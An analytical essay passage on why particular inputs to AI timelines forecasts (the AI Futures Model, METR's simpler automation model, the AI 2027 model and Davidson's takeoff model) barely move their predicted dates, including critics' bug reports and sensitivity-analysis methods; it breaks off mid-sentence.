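Data on steady past progress can't separate λ from r, and larger models have many more inputs that are hard to measure. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has 33 of them. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR, which tests what AI systems can do, cut the number to eight and still got a date in the early 2030s. He concluded that the larger model's results are "fairly robust to simplifications". That is roughly true of the median date but not of the later dates in the forecast. The two models also share so many assumptions that their agreement is weak evidence.

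### From time horizons to a compute requirement

The first milestone in the AI Futures Model is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. Bio Anchors and the FTM derived their training requirements from biology. The AI Futures Project instead uses METR's measurements of time horizon on coding tasks, in three steps:

1. Take the current time horizon and the rate at which it is doubling.
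2. Estimate how fast effective compute would be growing with human researchers alone, and use this to turn the trend over time into a trend over effective compute.
3. Extend that trend until the horizon reaches the length an Automated Coder is assumed to need.

The training requirement is the effective compute at which AI reaches the time horizon needed. It depends on that horizon, the present doubling time, and a factor for how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. The AI Futures Project expects doublings to get easier. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches.

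A separate curve gives the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. It passes through an estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today and reaches 100% at the requirement.

Automated coding speeds up research in the following way. The model adds up human and AI work on coding tasks and takes roughly the square root, to allow for duplicated effort. It combines the result with computing power for experiments and multiplies by "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. This gives research effort, which raises software efficiency S according to

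dS/dt = research effort × S^(1−β)

The exponent β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. It equals 1/r in the notation used for Davidson's model.

With inputs from Eli Lifland, one of its developers, the model gave a median date of late 2030 for an Automated Coder. His own forecast was mid-2032, to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data.

The developers' sensitivity analysis found that the date of the Automated Coder depends mostly on the three time-horizon inputs, and that the time from there to superintelligence depends mostly on how quickly AI's research taste improves with effective compute. Research taste has little effect before coding is automated. The developers also fixed the shares of computing power for training, experiments and running AI coders instead of calculating the best split, because they expected this to affect the results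 less than other things.

Inputs that control the feedback from automation have little influence early on because there is little feedback then. At Lifland's median settings, AI was speeding up software research by only about 10% when the model came out.

### Several inputs, one requirement

The three time-horizon inputs can offset one another. Suppose the horizon now doubles in *d* months, each doubling takes *k* times as long as the one before, and *n* doublings remain. If effective compute keeps growing at today's rate, reaching the required horizon takes

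d × (1 − k^n)/(1 − k) months

or simply *dn* months if *k* is 1. The table applies this to a current horizon of half an hour, with 2,000 working hours in a year.

| Doubling time now | Each further doubling takes | Horizon needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | as long as the last | 4 years | 77 months |
| 5.5 months | 10% less time | 4 years | 42 months |
| 3 months | as long as the last | 4 years | 42 months |
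| 5.5 months | as long as the last | 131 years | 105 months |
| 5.5 months | 10% less time | 131 years | 48 months |

Assuming that the horizon doubles every three months at a constant pace gives the same answer as assuming that it doubles every five and a half months and speeds up.

The last row shows a second kind of insensitivity. When each doubling takes 10% less time, raising the required horizon from four years to 131 adds only five or six months, because the later doublings are so short. Even an infinite horizon would take just 55 months. Lifland's median for the required horizon was 125 years, and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's was three. This difference matters much only to someone who thinks the trend is close to exponential.

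The revisions in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) fit this pattern. Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, and his median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the formula, with *k* at 0.9, the faster doubling would bring the date forward by about eleven months and the shorter horizon by less than two. Lifland's median moved by a similar amount, from early 2032 to mid-2030, and the update lists a faster doubling time for him but no change in the required horizon.

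A reader had already noticed on the model's website that raising *k* from 0.90 to 1.00 also lengthened the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, from 2.7 years to more than four, even though time horizons are supposed to matter only until the Automated Coder arrives. One of the developers suspected that any input that delayed the Automated Coder would do the same, because growth in computing power slows in later years, and tested this by delaying it in several ways.

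| Setting changed | Automated Coder | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| *k* raised to 0.99 | January 2040 | March 2044 |
| Doubling time raised to 9.5 months | December 2039 | February 2044 |
| Horizon needed at its maximum, *k* at 0.95 | July 2038 | August 2042 |
| The same, with a doubling time of 6 months | August 2040 | November 2044 |

In every case, superintelligence follows the Automated Coder by a little over four years. The developer added the correction that a higher requirement also makes the automation curve less steep, which can slow takeoff too. But this effect is the same whichever of the three inputs raised the requirement, because all they do is set it. The developer also couldn't delay the Automated Coder until 2040 by raising only the required horizon, even to its maximum. This is what one would expect from the formula when *k* is well below 1.

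A ranking of inputs therefore lists three sources of uncertainty where the model has one. If someone could estimate the requirement in another way, the model would need none of the three. Until then, the arrival date depends heavily on *k*. Kokotajlo found that a purely exponential trend delayed his Automated Coder by five years, to 2034, although a four-month doubling time brought it back to 2030. Kwa found that changing *k* could move the date from 2028 to 2049, and thought time horizon was too poorly defined for anyone to determine *k* precisely.

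### The simpler model

That was one reason for writing METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Kwa, who spent about 15 hours on it, left out time horizons altogether. The model has two equations:

dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f/(1−f) = (CS/E)^v

Here *f* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, L is human labour, C is computing power, and CS is effective compute. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so automation multiplies labour by 1/(1−*f*), the minimum boost in Davidson's model. The exponents α and ζ set how much research benefits from extra labour and compute.

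The second equation describes an S-shaped curve. The exponent *v* is the speed of automation, and its inverse is easier to interpret. Effective compute has to grow by a factor of e^(1/v) to raise automation from 50% to 73%. That factor is 4.5 if 1/*v* is 1.5, and 67 if 1/*v* is 4.2.

METR's note gives these ranges, which Kwa calls educated guesses drawn from other timeline models and from asking around:

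| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| 1/*v* | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Share of AI research automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Labour's share of research inputs, α/(α+ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Computing power | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more and more slowly |

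The larger model's other moving parts are missing or simplified:

| AI Futures Model | Simpler model |
|---|---|
| Research taste, with about six parameters of its own | No separate research taste |
| AI can eventually do all coding | Automation approaches 100% without reaching it |
| Extra work on some tasks makes up slightly for too little on others | It doesn't make up for it at all |
| AI starts out only somewhat faster than people on tasks it takes over | Automated tasks never hold up the work |
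| Labour and experiment compute are slight complements | Labour and compute combine in a Cobb-Douglas function |

Kwa meant most of these choices to be conservative. He names one exception, the Cobb-Douglas function, which brings the date forward. The assumption that automated tasks never hold up the work presumably brings it forward too.

The median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032. In most runs, software becomes 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient by 2035, and research output grows 300- to 3,000-fold.

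### What moves the date

For the sensitivity analysis, Kwa fixed one parameter at a time, drew all the others from their ranges, and plotted the median date, so the result doesn't depend on a single baseline. The date changed most with β and 1/*v*, and modestly with the other parameters.

The second equation explains most of this. Reaching 99% automation means raising the ratio *f*/(1−*f*) to 99. If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the wait is

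(1/v) × ln(99 ÷ today's ratio) ÷ annual growth in ln(CS)

At the start of 2026, the model has software efficiency growing 5-fold and computing power 2.6-fold a year, or 13-fold together. At that pace the waits, in years, are:

| 1/*v* | 25% automated today | 37.5% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 2.85 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| 4.2 | 9.3 | 8.4 | 7.5 |

The middle of the table gives late 2031, less than a year before the full simulation's median. Varying 1/*v* across its range moves the date by five or six years. Raising today's share of automation from 25% to 50% moves it by about one year, because that increase covers a small part of the curve up to 99%.

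The parameter β doesn't appear in that formula, since it determines whether growth stays constant. After a thousandfold improvement in software, sustaining the same percentage growth takes 8 times as much research output if β is 0.3, and 1,000 times as much if β is 1.

Changing labour's share has almost no effect in runs that reach 99% automation around 2034, even though automation affects research only through labour. The growth of research output is the sum of labour growth and compute growth, weighted by their shares. In these runs, the two grow at about the same rate once labour includes the boost from automation.

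At the slow end, the simulations show larger changes than the table does, because labour and compute grow more slowly after 2029. According to METR's note, the median date reaches 2036 only if 1/*v* exceeds 3.6, and a β of 0.9 delays it only to 2034. A date later than 2036 would require both slow automation and a high β. Kwa's range for 1/*v* is 1.5 to 4.2, and David Rein, also cited in the note, would raise the lower end to 2.1. The 1/*v* values that give a date of 2036 are therefore well within the range that people defend.

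### How much the agreement shows

The two models give similar dates, but for different milestones. Kwa's milestone is the automation of 99% of AI research, while the AI Futures Model's Automated Coder only has to take over the programming. Someone who put the same beliefs into both models would expect the Automated Coder to arrive first.

The AI Futures Model also leaves more room for a late arrival than the simpler model does. With Lifland's inputs, it gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after 2062, and Lifland thought the chance should be higher. Most runs of the simpler model reach 99% automation by the early or mid-2030s. One of the AI Futures Model's developers told Kwa that the simpler model seemed "implausibly confident in 99% automation before 2040". Kwa agreed that his own views were more uncertain than the model's output.

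The late dates disappeared because Kwa replaced *k*, the input that produced many of them, with 1/*v*, which covers a narrower range of outcomes. The change shows what happens to the forecast if one trusts guesses about the speed of automation more than guesses about time horizons, but it provides little evidence about whether *k* matters.

Kwa's argument for doing so was that if AI speeds up coding 1.6-fold at the start of 2026, then in the simpler model it has automated 37.5% of the work. If the share was at most 20% a year earlier, the automation curve must already be fairly steep, and dates as late as 2049 look unlikely. The developer replied that there was very little evidence about the current speed-up or its trend, and corrected the figure of 1.6, which came from the project's own website, to 1.8.

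That small correction moves the projected date by more than a year. Extending the curve at a constant pace from 20% in January 2025 through 37.5% in January 2026 gives 99% automation in late 2031. With a speed-up of 1.8, the 2026 share is 44%, and the date moves to early 2030. Both sides agreed that direct measurements of the speed-up might become the better guide by the end of 2026.

Other omissions do seem harmless. A commenter on *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* replaced the Cobb-Douglas function with one in which a shortage of labour or compute can hold back research. Like many economists, the commenter had expected this to be crucial, but it moved the date by perhaps two years. Kwa attributes this to the ratio of labour to compute changing only 10- to 100-fold over the period. One of the AI Futures Model's developers pointed out that this limit doesn't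 hold in their model, where AI can take over all of the coding and labour can grow without limit. Kwa's simplification is safe because he also simplified his model by stopping automation short of 100%.

The same commenter then switched off algorithmic progress entirely. The model still reached 99% automation by 2045, because growth in computing power alone is eventually enough to reach that level. The commenter concluded that the shape of the automation curve and the assumed growth of compute drive much of the result. But removing algorithmic progress delayed the date by about 13 years, so the amount of progress matters even though the details of how research produces better software may not matter much.

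Both models share the assumptions that matter most here. They use the same kind of equation for software progress and an S-shaped automation curve based on the logarithm of effective compute. Kwa chose the path of computing power after 2030 to approximate the one in the AI Futures Model. Neither model treats data as a separate constraint. If any of these assumptions is wrong, both dates will probably be wrong in the same direction. Kwa wanted to test the simpler model on data from before 2026, but there was too little automation then for a useful test.

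### Later versions

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the requirement for an Automated Coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe one based on AI companies' revenue and another, their favourite, based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. They were surprised that these methods and the time-horizon method gave similar dates, and found this somewhat encouraging.

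They also offer a model of coding uplift with only three inputs. If uplift is now *u*, an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of U, and *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, the wait is

d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. Together they put the Automated Coder 21 months away, in May 2028. Raising its uplift to 32, the value in the full model, adds less than four months. Today's uplift matters more. Setting it to 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, shortens the wait to 13 months, while 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly a lower bound, lengthens it to almost 45.

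The similar dates from the three methods are hard to interpret because the same people chose the inputs for all of them. In a footnote to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the three-input model's results before he set his values for uplift.

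Changing the forecaster made more difference than changing the method. After adjustments for factors outside the model, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. The dates by which they were 90% confident it would arrive ranged from April 2030 to October 2070.

In July, Kwa (2026) estimated from the amount of code merged at Anthropic that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagreed. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's,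 had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then.

They kept only the model runs that matched the new estimate. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher, a system that could replace all of a company's human researchers, became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The simple and complex methods again roughly agreed, but now on dates much earlier than their makers had expected in August. The team looked for the mistake in the original model but reached no firm conclusion.

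In Kwa's February model, AI speeds up software progress by a factor of (1/(1−*f*))^α. With the parameters at the middle of their ranges, this factor is only about 1.2 in November 2026, so a factor of 1.7 would also be higher than this model predicts. The table shows how much of AI research would have to be automated to give a factor of 1.7, and how long it would then take to reach 99% automation at the model's early-2026 growth rate.

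| α | Share automated | Further wait for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 99.5% | none |
| 0.21 | 92% | 2.4 years |
| 0.35 | 78% | 3.7 years |

The exponent α depends mainly on labour's share of research inputs. That share had only a modest effect in Kwa's sensitivity analysis because Kwa set today's level of automation separately. If a forecaster instead infers that level from an observed speed-up in research, α can move the arrival date by years.

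## Two inputs whose unimportance was disputed

The AI Futures Model replaced a simpler timelines model that the same group published in April 2025 alongside the story *AI 2027*. In the earlier model, a user could reduce one input, AI's current time horizon, to almost nothing and still get 2026 as the most likely arrival date. The FTM has a similar oddity in the curve that converts effective compute into a share of tasks. Critics of both models blamed the equations for these results.

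### A starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds

The AI 2027 timelines model forecasts when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder". Lifland explains in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode about *AI 2027*, that such an AI would be as useful as 30 copies of every programmer at the company, each working 30 times as fast. The simpler of the model's two methods starts from the length of task that AI could then complete 80% of the time, which was 15 minutes, and projects when that length will reach a threshold. Lifland set the threshold at ten years of work, and another forecaster on the project set it at six weeks.

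In about 45% of the model's runs, the horizon doubles at a steady pace, typically every 4.5 months. In another 45%, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, which the project calls superexponential growth. In the remaining 10%, doublings get slower. The model then brings all the dates forward to allow for AI speeding up research.

In a long critique published in June 2025, the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, pointed out that every run started from exactly 15 minutes, although METR's measurements have wide error bars. Another reader had replaced the 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds. The forecast for the superhuman coder still peaked in mid-2026, with a median of 2035.

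That is a sixty-billion-fold reduction, which adds 36 doublings to the distance AI has to cover. To see why they cost so little, suppose the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes 10% less time. The formula for shrinking doublings in the AI Futures Model applies here too, so the total wait for *n* doublings is

6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … = 6 × (1 − 0.9^n)/(1 − 0.9) months

As *n* grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 6/0.1, or 60 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into five years.

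| Doublings needed | Each takes 6 months | Each takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 months | 39.1 months |
| 20 | 120 months | 52.7 months |
| 30 | 180 months | 57.5 months |
| 40 | 240 months | 59.1 months |
| 50 | 300 months | 59.7 months |

Lowering the AI's starting horizon a thousandfold adds about ten doublings. If it originally needed 20 doublings, it now needs 30, which takes less than five months longer. The formula shortens each doubling according to how many have happened since the simulation began, regardless of how capable the AI is. The extra doublings are therefore needed at the start, when the AI is least capable, but they lengthen the forecast only by the time the last ten doublings take, and those are the shortest.

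The table below uses the model's typical settings, with a first doubling of 4.5 months, a threshold of ten years and 2,000 working hours a year. It leaves out the speed-up from AI doing research.

| Starting horizon | Steady doublings | Shrinking doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

The lower start adds more than 13 years in the steady case but eight months in the shrinking one, so the starting horizon is unimportant only in the shrinking branch of the model. This also explains why the reader's test left the peak in 2026 but moved the median from August 2027 (with Lifland's settings) to 2035. Runs with shrinking doublings barely changed and kept the peak where it was, but they make up less than half of the total, so the median also depended on the other runs.

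### The reply

The AI Futures Project accepted the arithmetic but thought the test was unfair. In its view, the doubling time should depend on how capable AI is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. It should be lengthened enough that when the horizon reaches 15 minutes, it is doubling as fast as it was in 2025. On a graph, this moves the whole curve to the right.

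Moving the curve greatly changes the arrival date. In the example with the six-month doubling, an AI that starts ten doublings lower would need about 17 months for its first doubling and 112 months for all ten. If the first doubling stays at six months, those ten doublings add five months. With the model's own settings and the curve moved, starting from 15 nanoseconds would delay the superhuman coder by about 160 years.

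A modest change to the starting horizon shows the same pattern as setting it to 15 nanoseconds, a value that nobody thinks is realistic and that the project doubted was meaningful. With the model's settings, cutting the starting horizon to a quarter delays the superhuman coder by a month and a half if the first doubling stays the same, and by almost 11 months if the curve moves. The project told titotal that giving the starting horizon a range wouldn't affect the results much. That was true of the code as it stood, because of the behavior titotal was criticizing.

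So the starting horizon and the first doubling time are linked, much as λ and r are in the FTM. Changing one without the other produces a scenario that the project's own theory rules out.

The date at which the horizon becomes infinite depends only on the length of the first doubling and how much less time each doubling takes than the one before. Changing that reduction from 10% to 5% moves the date in the example from 60 months away to 120. But the original model used a single value, 10%, instead of a range. Lifland says on AXRP that he set it to a value that seemed roughly reasonable.

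### Whether doublings should shrink

The case for shrinking doublings doesn't rest much on past data. Lifland's main argument, which also underlies the AI Futures Model, is that steady doublings could never produce the infinite horizon he eventually expects. He also thinks long tasks have more in common with one another than short ones do. Going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires learning many separate skills, but an AI that can manage a hundred-year project already plans well and notices its mistakes, so it has little left to learn before managing a 500-year one.

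titotal found this too thin to support such an unusual curve. At the model's settings, AI goes from handling tasks of a thousand working years to tasks of ten thousand in about five weeks, and it isn't clear what would change in those five weeks to make the AI so much more reliable. titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the data about equally well. One of them, with shrinking doublings, reached an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other had only got to a few months.

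The project withdrew one of its arguments for acceleration, that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. It also agreed that a graph it had publicised didn't come from the model, and it paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Lifland intuitively estimated how hard various doublings would be before checking what his estimates implied about the curve. They implied that it accelerates too much at short horizons compared with long ones. He kept the same type of curve for the AI Futures Model because he couldn't find a better one that was as simple, but he used a range of values for the rate of shrinkage.

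Lifland still thinks doublings get easier, and now puts about 90% on it. But he says the shape of the acceleration is very hard to set, and calls this one of the method's two biggest limitations. The host, Daniel Filan, asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the same data and put the infinite horizon in 2045. Lifland thought forecasters couldn't avoid this problem until they had a trend with more agreement about how to extend it.

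titotal gave some ground too. A curve that breaks down eventually may still be a decent approximation for a few years, and a revised version of the model that gave the 10% a range was a clear improvement. titotal also retracted a claim that the project had left one of the model's inputs out of its write-up.

I think Lifland has the weaker side of this dispute. His argument about infinite horizons supports some acceleration at some point, and if he is right, it makes sense that the choice between a ten-year and a hundred-year threshold hardly matters. But the argument doesn't explain why the starting horizon would be unimportant, and it doesn't justify the 10% figure.

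### The task curve in the Full Takeoff Model

The FTM requires a curve that gives the share of cognitive tasks AI can do at every level of effective compute. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson compares the tasks to a landscape that a rising tide slowly covers, an image he takes from Moravec. The curve describes how much land is under water at each height of the tide.

Users of Davidson's model choose the training requirement for 100% of tasks and the effective FLOP gap between 20% and 100%. The program fills in the rest of this curve, interpolating between the two ends of the gap, as Davidson explains in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*. In effect, he assumed that most of what matters about the curve's shape depends on the size of the gap. He calls the 20% mark "fairly arbitrary" on Open Philanthropy's page for the report. A single success such as self-driving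 cars could be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

A later critic read the program's code and traced the trouble to the tasks below 20%, which a wider gap also spreads out. The code divides the gap into seven equal steps on a logarithmic scale. AI can do 50% of tasks four steps below the full requirement and 20% of tasks seven steps below. The code then continues downwards in steps of the same size, placing 10% at eight and a half steps, 5% at nine and a half, and the very first tasks at ten and a half.

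Suppose someone thinks the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than Davidson thought, but agrees with him about the easiest 20%. They might expect language models to manage the easy tasks but the hard ones to require learning by trial and error, which can take far more compute. AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft, took about 10,000 times as much compute to train as GPT-1, an early language model of about the same size. To enter this belief in the FTM, they raise the full requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP and the gap from four OOMs to seven. This keeps the requirement for the easiest 20% at 10³² FLOP, but lowers the requirement for the easiest 5% by about one OOM.

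The 6% mark, where investors wake up, therefore comes about two and a half years earlier, only because the last tasks are harder. The critic found an even stranger case starting from Kokotajlo's settings. Raising the full requirement from 3×10²⁹ to 10³³ FLOP and the gap from two OOMs to five makes both 20% and 100% automation harder, yet investors wake up sooner.

The critic then rewrote the curve so that the requirements for 0%, 5% and 10% are fixed at 1%, 3.7% and 13.9% of the requirement for 20%. The requirement for 50% is a weighted average of those for 20% and 100%, with about 0.5% of the weight on the requirement for 100%. The critic chose these numbers to reproduce Davidson's curve at his best-guess settings, so the two versions differ only when someone changes the inputs. The table gives the requirements as powers of ten.

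| Share of tasks | Best guess, either version | Harder last tasks, Davidson's code | Harder last tasks, new code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30.6 | 29.5 | 30.6 |
| 10% | 31.1 | 30.5 | 31.1 |
| 20% | 32.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| 50% | 33.7 | 35.0 | 36.7 |
| 100% | 36.0 | 39.0 | 39.0 |

With the new code, making the last tasks harder no longer affects when investors wake up. Takeoff lasts 11 years, compared with 8.6 in Davidson's version. Some of that difference probably comes from the middle of the curve, because the critic's change also raised the requirement for the 50% mark by 1.7 OOMs.

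The critic also tried the opposite belief, that once AI can do 20% of tasks, some clever trick will let it do all the others with hardly any more compute. One of Davidson's reviewers suggests something similar in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, writing that a new prompting strategy or network design might push AI "rapidly over the finish line" within a few years. Representing this belief in the FTM means lowering the full requirement to 10³² FLOP and closing the gap between it and the requirement for 20% of tasks.

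| Effect of closing the gap | Davidson's code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Investors wake up | 3 years later | no change |
| Full automation | a little over 1 year earlier | 3.4 years earlier |
| Length of takeoff | just over 9 months | about a month longer than that |

When the gap closes, Davidson's code bunches all the tasks together, so AI can do almost nothing until it can do everything, and investors have no reason to wake up early. This delays progress by about two years, which is small next to the FTM's 37-year range for full automation, and takeoff is about equally fast in either version. Davidson's view of the gap therefore holds up fairly well for the arrival date. It holds up much less well for the date when investors wake up, which moves by up to three years in a direction that users have no reason to expect from their own beliefs.

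Davidson defended his curve in comments on a draft of the critique. He argued that if tasks above 20% are bunched together, we should expect the tasks below 20% to be more bunched together too. The critic accepted that this was a drawback of the new code, which was only meant to expose the assumption. Davidson's argument is reasonable when the new information is about tasks in general, but not when it is only about the hardest ones.

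Davidson's code also conflicts with his beliefs about the easy tasks. He expects the distance from 1% to 20% of tasks to be at least about as large as that from 20% to 100%, which is four OOMs at his best guess. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he reasons that the economic value of AI had been doubling about every two years, while training runs grew tenfold over the same period. If AI could already do 1% of tasks, it would need more than four further doublings to reach 20%. The code sets that distance at only about two OOMs. When the critic widened it to match Davidson's belief, full automation came a little over two years earlier.

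### What varying the inputs can't reveal

A model can be sound even if an input that ought to matter has no effect on its output. The parallelisation penalty legitimately drops out of a steady forecast because past progress already includes the effect of duplicated work. The starting horizon dropped out by mistake, because the code counted doublings from the wrong place. A sensitivity analysis would give both inputs a low score, and only the derivation shows whether that score is justified.

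People can also vary a model's inputs and still miss a problem of this kind. *The practical value of flawed models*, an essay responding to titotal, describes an earlier attempt to examine the AI 2027 code. The writer had found the accelerating curve suspicious and set its probability to about zero. This removed the curve from the results but didn't show what was wrong with it, and the writer didn't notice how strange it was.

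titotal found another fault by running the model backwards. The model assumed that AI was already speeding up research 1.1-fold and that a superhuman coder would speed it up about 8.5-fold, and it filled in the values between. Extended back to 2022, the same formula implied that AI had then been slowing research down, to about 0.6 times its normal speed. Lifland had meant to interpolate the *extra* speed, from 0.1 to 7.5, which can never fall below zero. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the faulty version gave a 3.1-fold speed-up and the intended one 1.9-fold.

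Correcting this bug alone delayed the median date by nine months, more than the eight months added by changing 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds in the branch with shrinking doublings. Together with other corrections, many of them prompted by titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, it moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

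The model also had a deeper flaw that new input values wouldn't have fixed. It assumed that if AI made researchers twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast. But as Lifland explains on AXRP, improvements get harder to find, so a laboratory with AI help is also working on harder problems than it would be without it. Even an AI that sped up today's research a millionfold would achieve little if algorithms were already close to perfect. The AI Futures Model includes these diminishing returns, which is one reason its dates are later.

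The FTM's basic formula might have a similar weakness. It multiplies hardware by software, so a better algorithm is worth the same factor at any scale. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* argues that the benefit may grow with scale. In one comparison, to match a transformer, the design behind today's language models, an older type of network needed compute proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power 1.18. Over the 12 OOMs from the training runs of the time to Davidson's requirement, this would make the transformer's advantage 150 times larger than the FTM assumes. At half an OOM a year, that is equivalent to about four years of progress. The figure is very uncertain because the comparison covers only one change of design, but varying the FTM's inputs would not have revealed the issue.

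The reviewer suggested starting the FTM in 2012 and checking how well it predicts the following decade. The bug in the AI 2027 model shows that such a test can catch a serious error. Passing the test would be less informative than failing it, because titotal's two curves both matched the past, yet one put AI's time horizon in 2030 at a few months and the other made it infinite.

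## Why these inputs matter little, and which disputes are worth settling

The table compares the cases, with the cause of each small shift and the condition under which the shift would grow.

| Input | Range tested | Shift in the date | Why so small | When it grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on the biological anchors | 10 points moved from short to long horizon | 5 years for TAI in Bio Anchors, 2.5 for full automation in the FTM | The weights balance around the median | Someone commits to a single horizon length |
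| Hardware price-performance | Doubling every 2 or 3 years | 0.4 years for a milestone 10 OOMs away | Small share of total growth | Growth from spending and algorithms slows (4.8 years) |
| Substitution between tasks | ρ from −1 to −0.25 | 2.2 years for full automation | Acts mostly when little time remains | AI automates research long before other work |
| Parallelisation penalty | λ of 1 or 0.5, with r refitted | 2 to 9 months for full automation | Past progress already includes the waste | Research effort surges, or r isn't refitted |
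| Labour's share of research inputs | 0.12 to 0.35 | Almost none for 99% automation of AI research around 2034 | Labour and compute grow about equally fast | Labour outruns compute |
| Time horizon an Automated Coder needs | 4 or 131 working years | 6 months for the Automated Coder | Later doublings take very little time | Doublings stay the same length (28 months) |
| Starting horizon in the AI 2027 model | 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds | 8 months for a superhuman coder | The code shortens doublings wherever AI starts | Doublings stay the same length (13 years) |
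| Task curve below 20% in the FTM | Davidson's code or his critic's, with the gap closed | About 2 years for full automation | Mainly changes when investors wake up | The milestone is the investors' awakening (3 years) |

### Five ways to lose influence

Hardware price-performance matters little because it accounts for only about 15% of recent growth in effective compute. If spending stopped rising and algorithms kept improving at their recent pace, hardware's share would rise to about a quarter, but total growth would be much slower.

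The elasticity of substitution and, in the AI Futures Model, research taste take effect too late to change the milestone's arrival date much. This may not hold for a different milestone, so anyone who changes the milestone has to test both inputs again.

The parallelisation penalty cancels out because the modeller estimates the returns to research from the same history that contains the duplicated work. This is the most dependable of the five reasons because it follows from algebra rather than a guess about how large something will be. But it holds only if research effort grows steadily.

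Some inputs affect the arrival date only through another quantity. The anchor weights and the AI Futures Model's three time-horizon inputs affect it through the training requirement. In the METR model, labour's share affects it through the growth of research output, and has no effect if labour and compute grow equally fast. If computing power grew 2.6-fold a year and labour, including AI's contribution, grew tenfold, research output would grow 3.1-fold a year with a labour share of 0.12 and 4.2-fold with a share of 0.35 (assuming constant returns to the two inputs together). It is usually better to estimate the quantity such an input affects than to argue about the input.

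In the remaining cases, such as the starting horizon in the AI 2027 model, the input barely changes the arrival date because of how the equations are structured, so its small effect doesn't justify ignoring it.

### What one-at-a-time tests leave out

Andrea Saltelli, a sensitivity analysis specialist who co-wrote the 2017 review *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, has a geometric objection to varying one input at a time. If every input is scaled to run from −1 to 1, the possible combinations fill a cube with as many dimensions as there are inputs. Varying one input at a time tests only the cube's centre and points along the axes through it, all of which lie within the ball that just touches the cube's faces.

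Changing one input at a time misses almost every possible combination, because almost every combination has several inputs away from their best guesses at once. If the possible combinations form a cube centered on the best guesses, all the tested ones lie inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. With two inputs, the ball is a circle that covers 79% of a square. With seven, the number in Davidson's published ranking, it fills less than 4% of the cube, and with the 33 inputs of the AI Futures Model, it fills about two parts in ten quadrillion.

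Testing an input around only one baseline can mislead, because the inputs' effects in timeline models don't simply add up. A test of the hardware dispute around the fast baseline leaves out the slow setting, where the dispute matters.

Global methods have limited use here because they can obscure an input that matters only under some conditions. If a forecaster gives equal odds to the fast and slow settings and to hardware doubling times of two and three years, hardware accounts for 1.4% of the variance in the date by itself and 2.4% when its interaction with the other growth is included. These shares are small because uncertainty about spending and algorithms accounts for most of the variance. In the slow setting, however, the difference between the two hardware doubling times still moves the date by nearly five years. As well as computing a global index, it is therefore worth repeating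 the test under the few conditions that would change the ranking, such as a stall in spending.

Kwa's test of the METR model partly avoids Saltelli's objection, since it doesn't depend on a single baseline. But because it plots a median, it can still miss an input that matters only when several inputs are near the ends of their ranges.

### What an answer would be worth

The value of settling a dispute depends on how far the answer could move the arrival date, how likely research is to produce an answer, and whether anyone would then act differently. These factors multiply, so if any of them is zero, the research has no value for forecasting.

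Decision theorists make this precise with the expected value of information. For a decision-maker who wants to keep costs down, the value of learning an input exactly is

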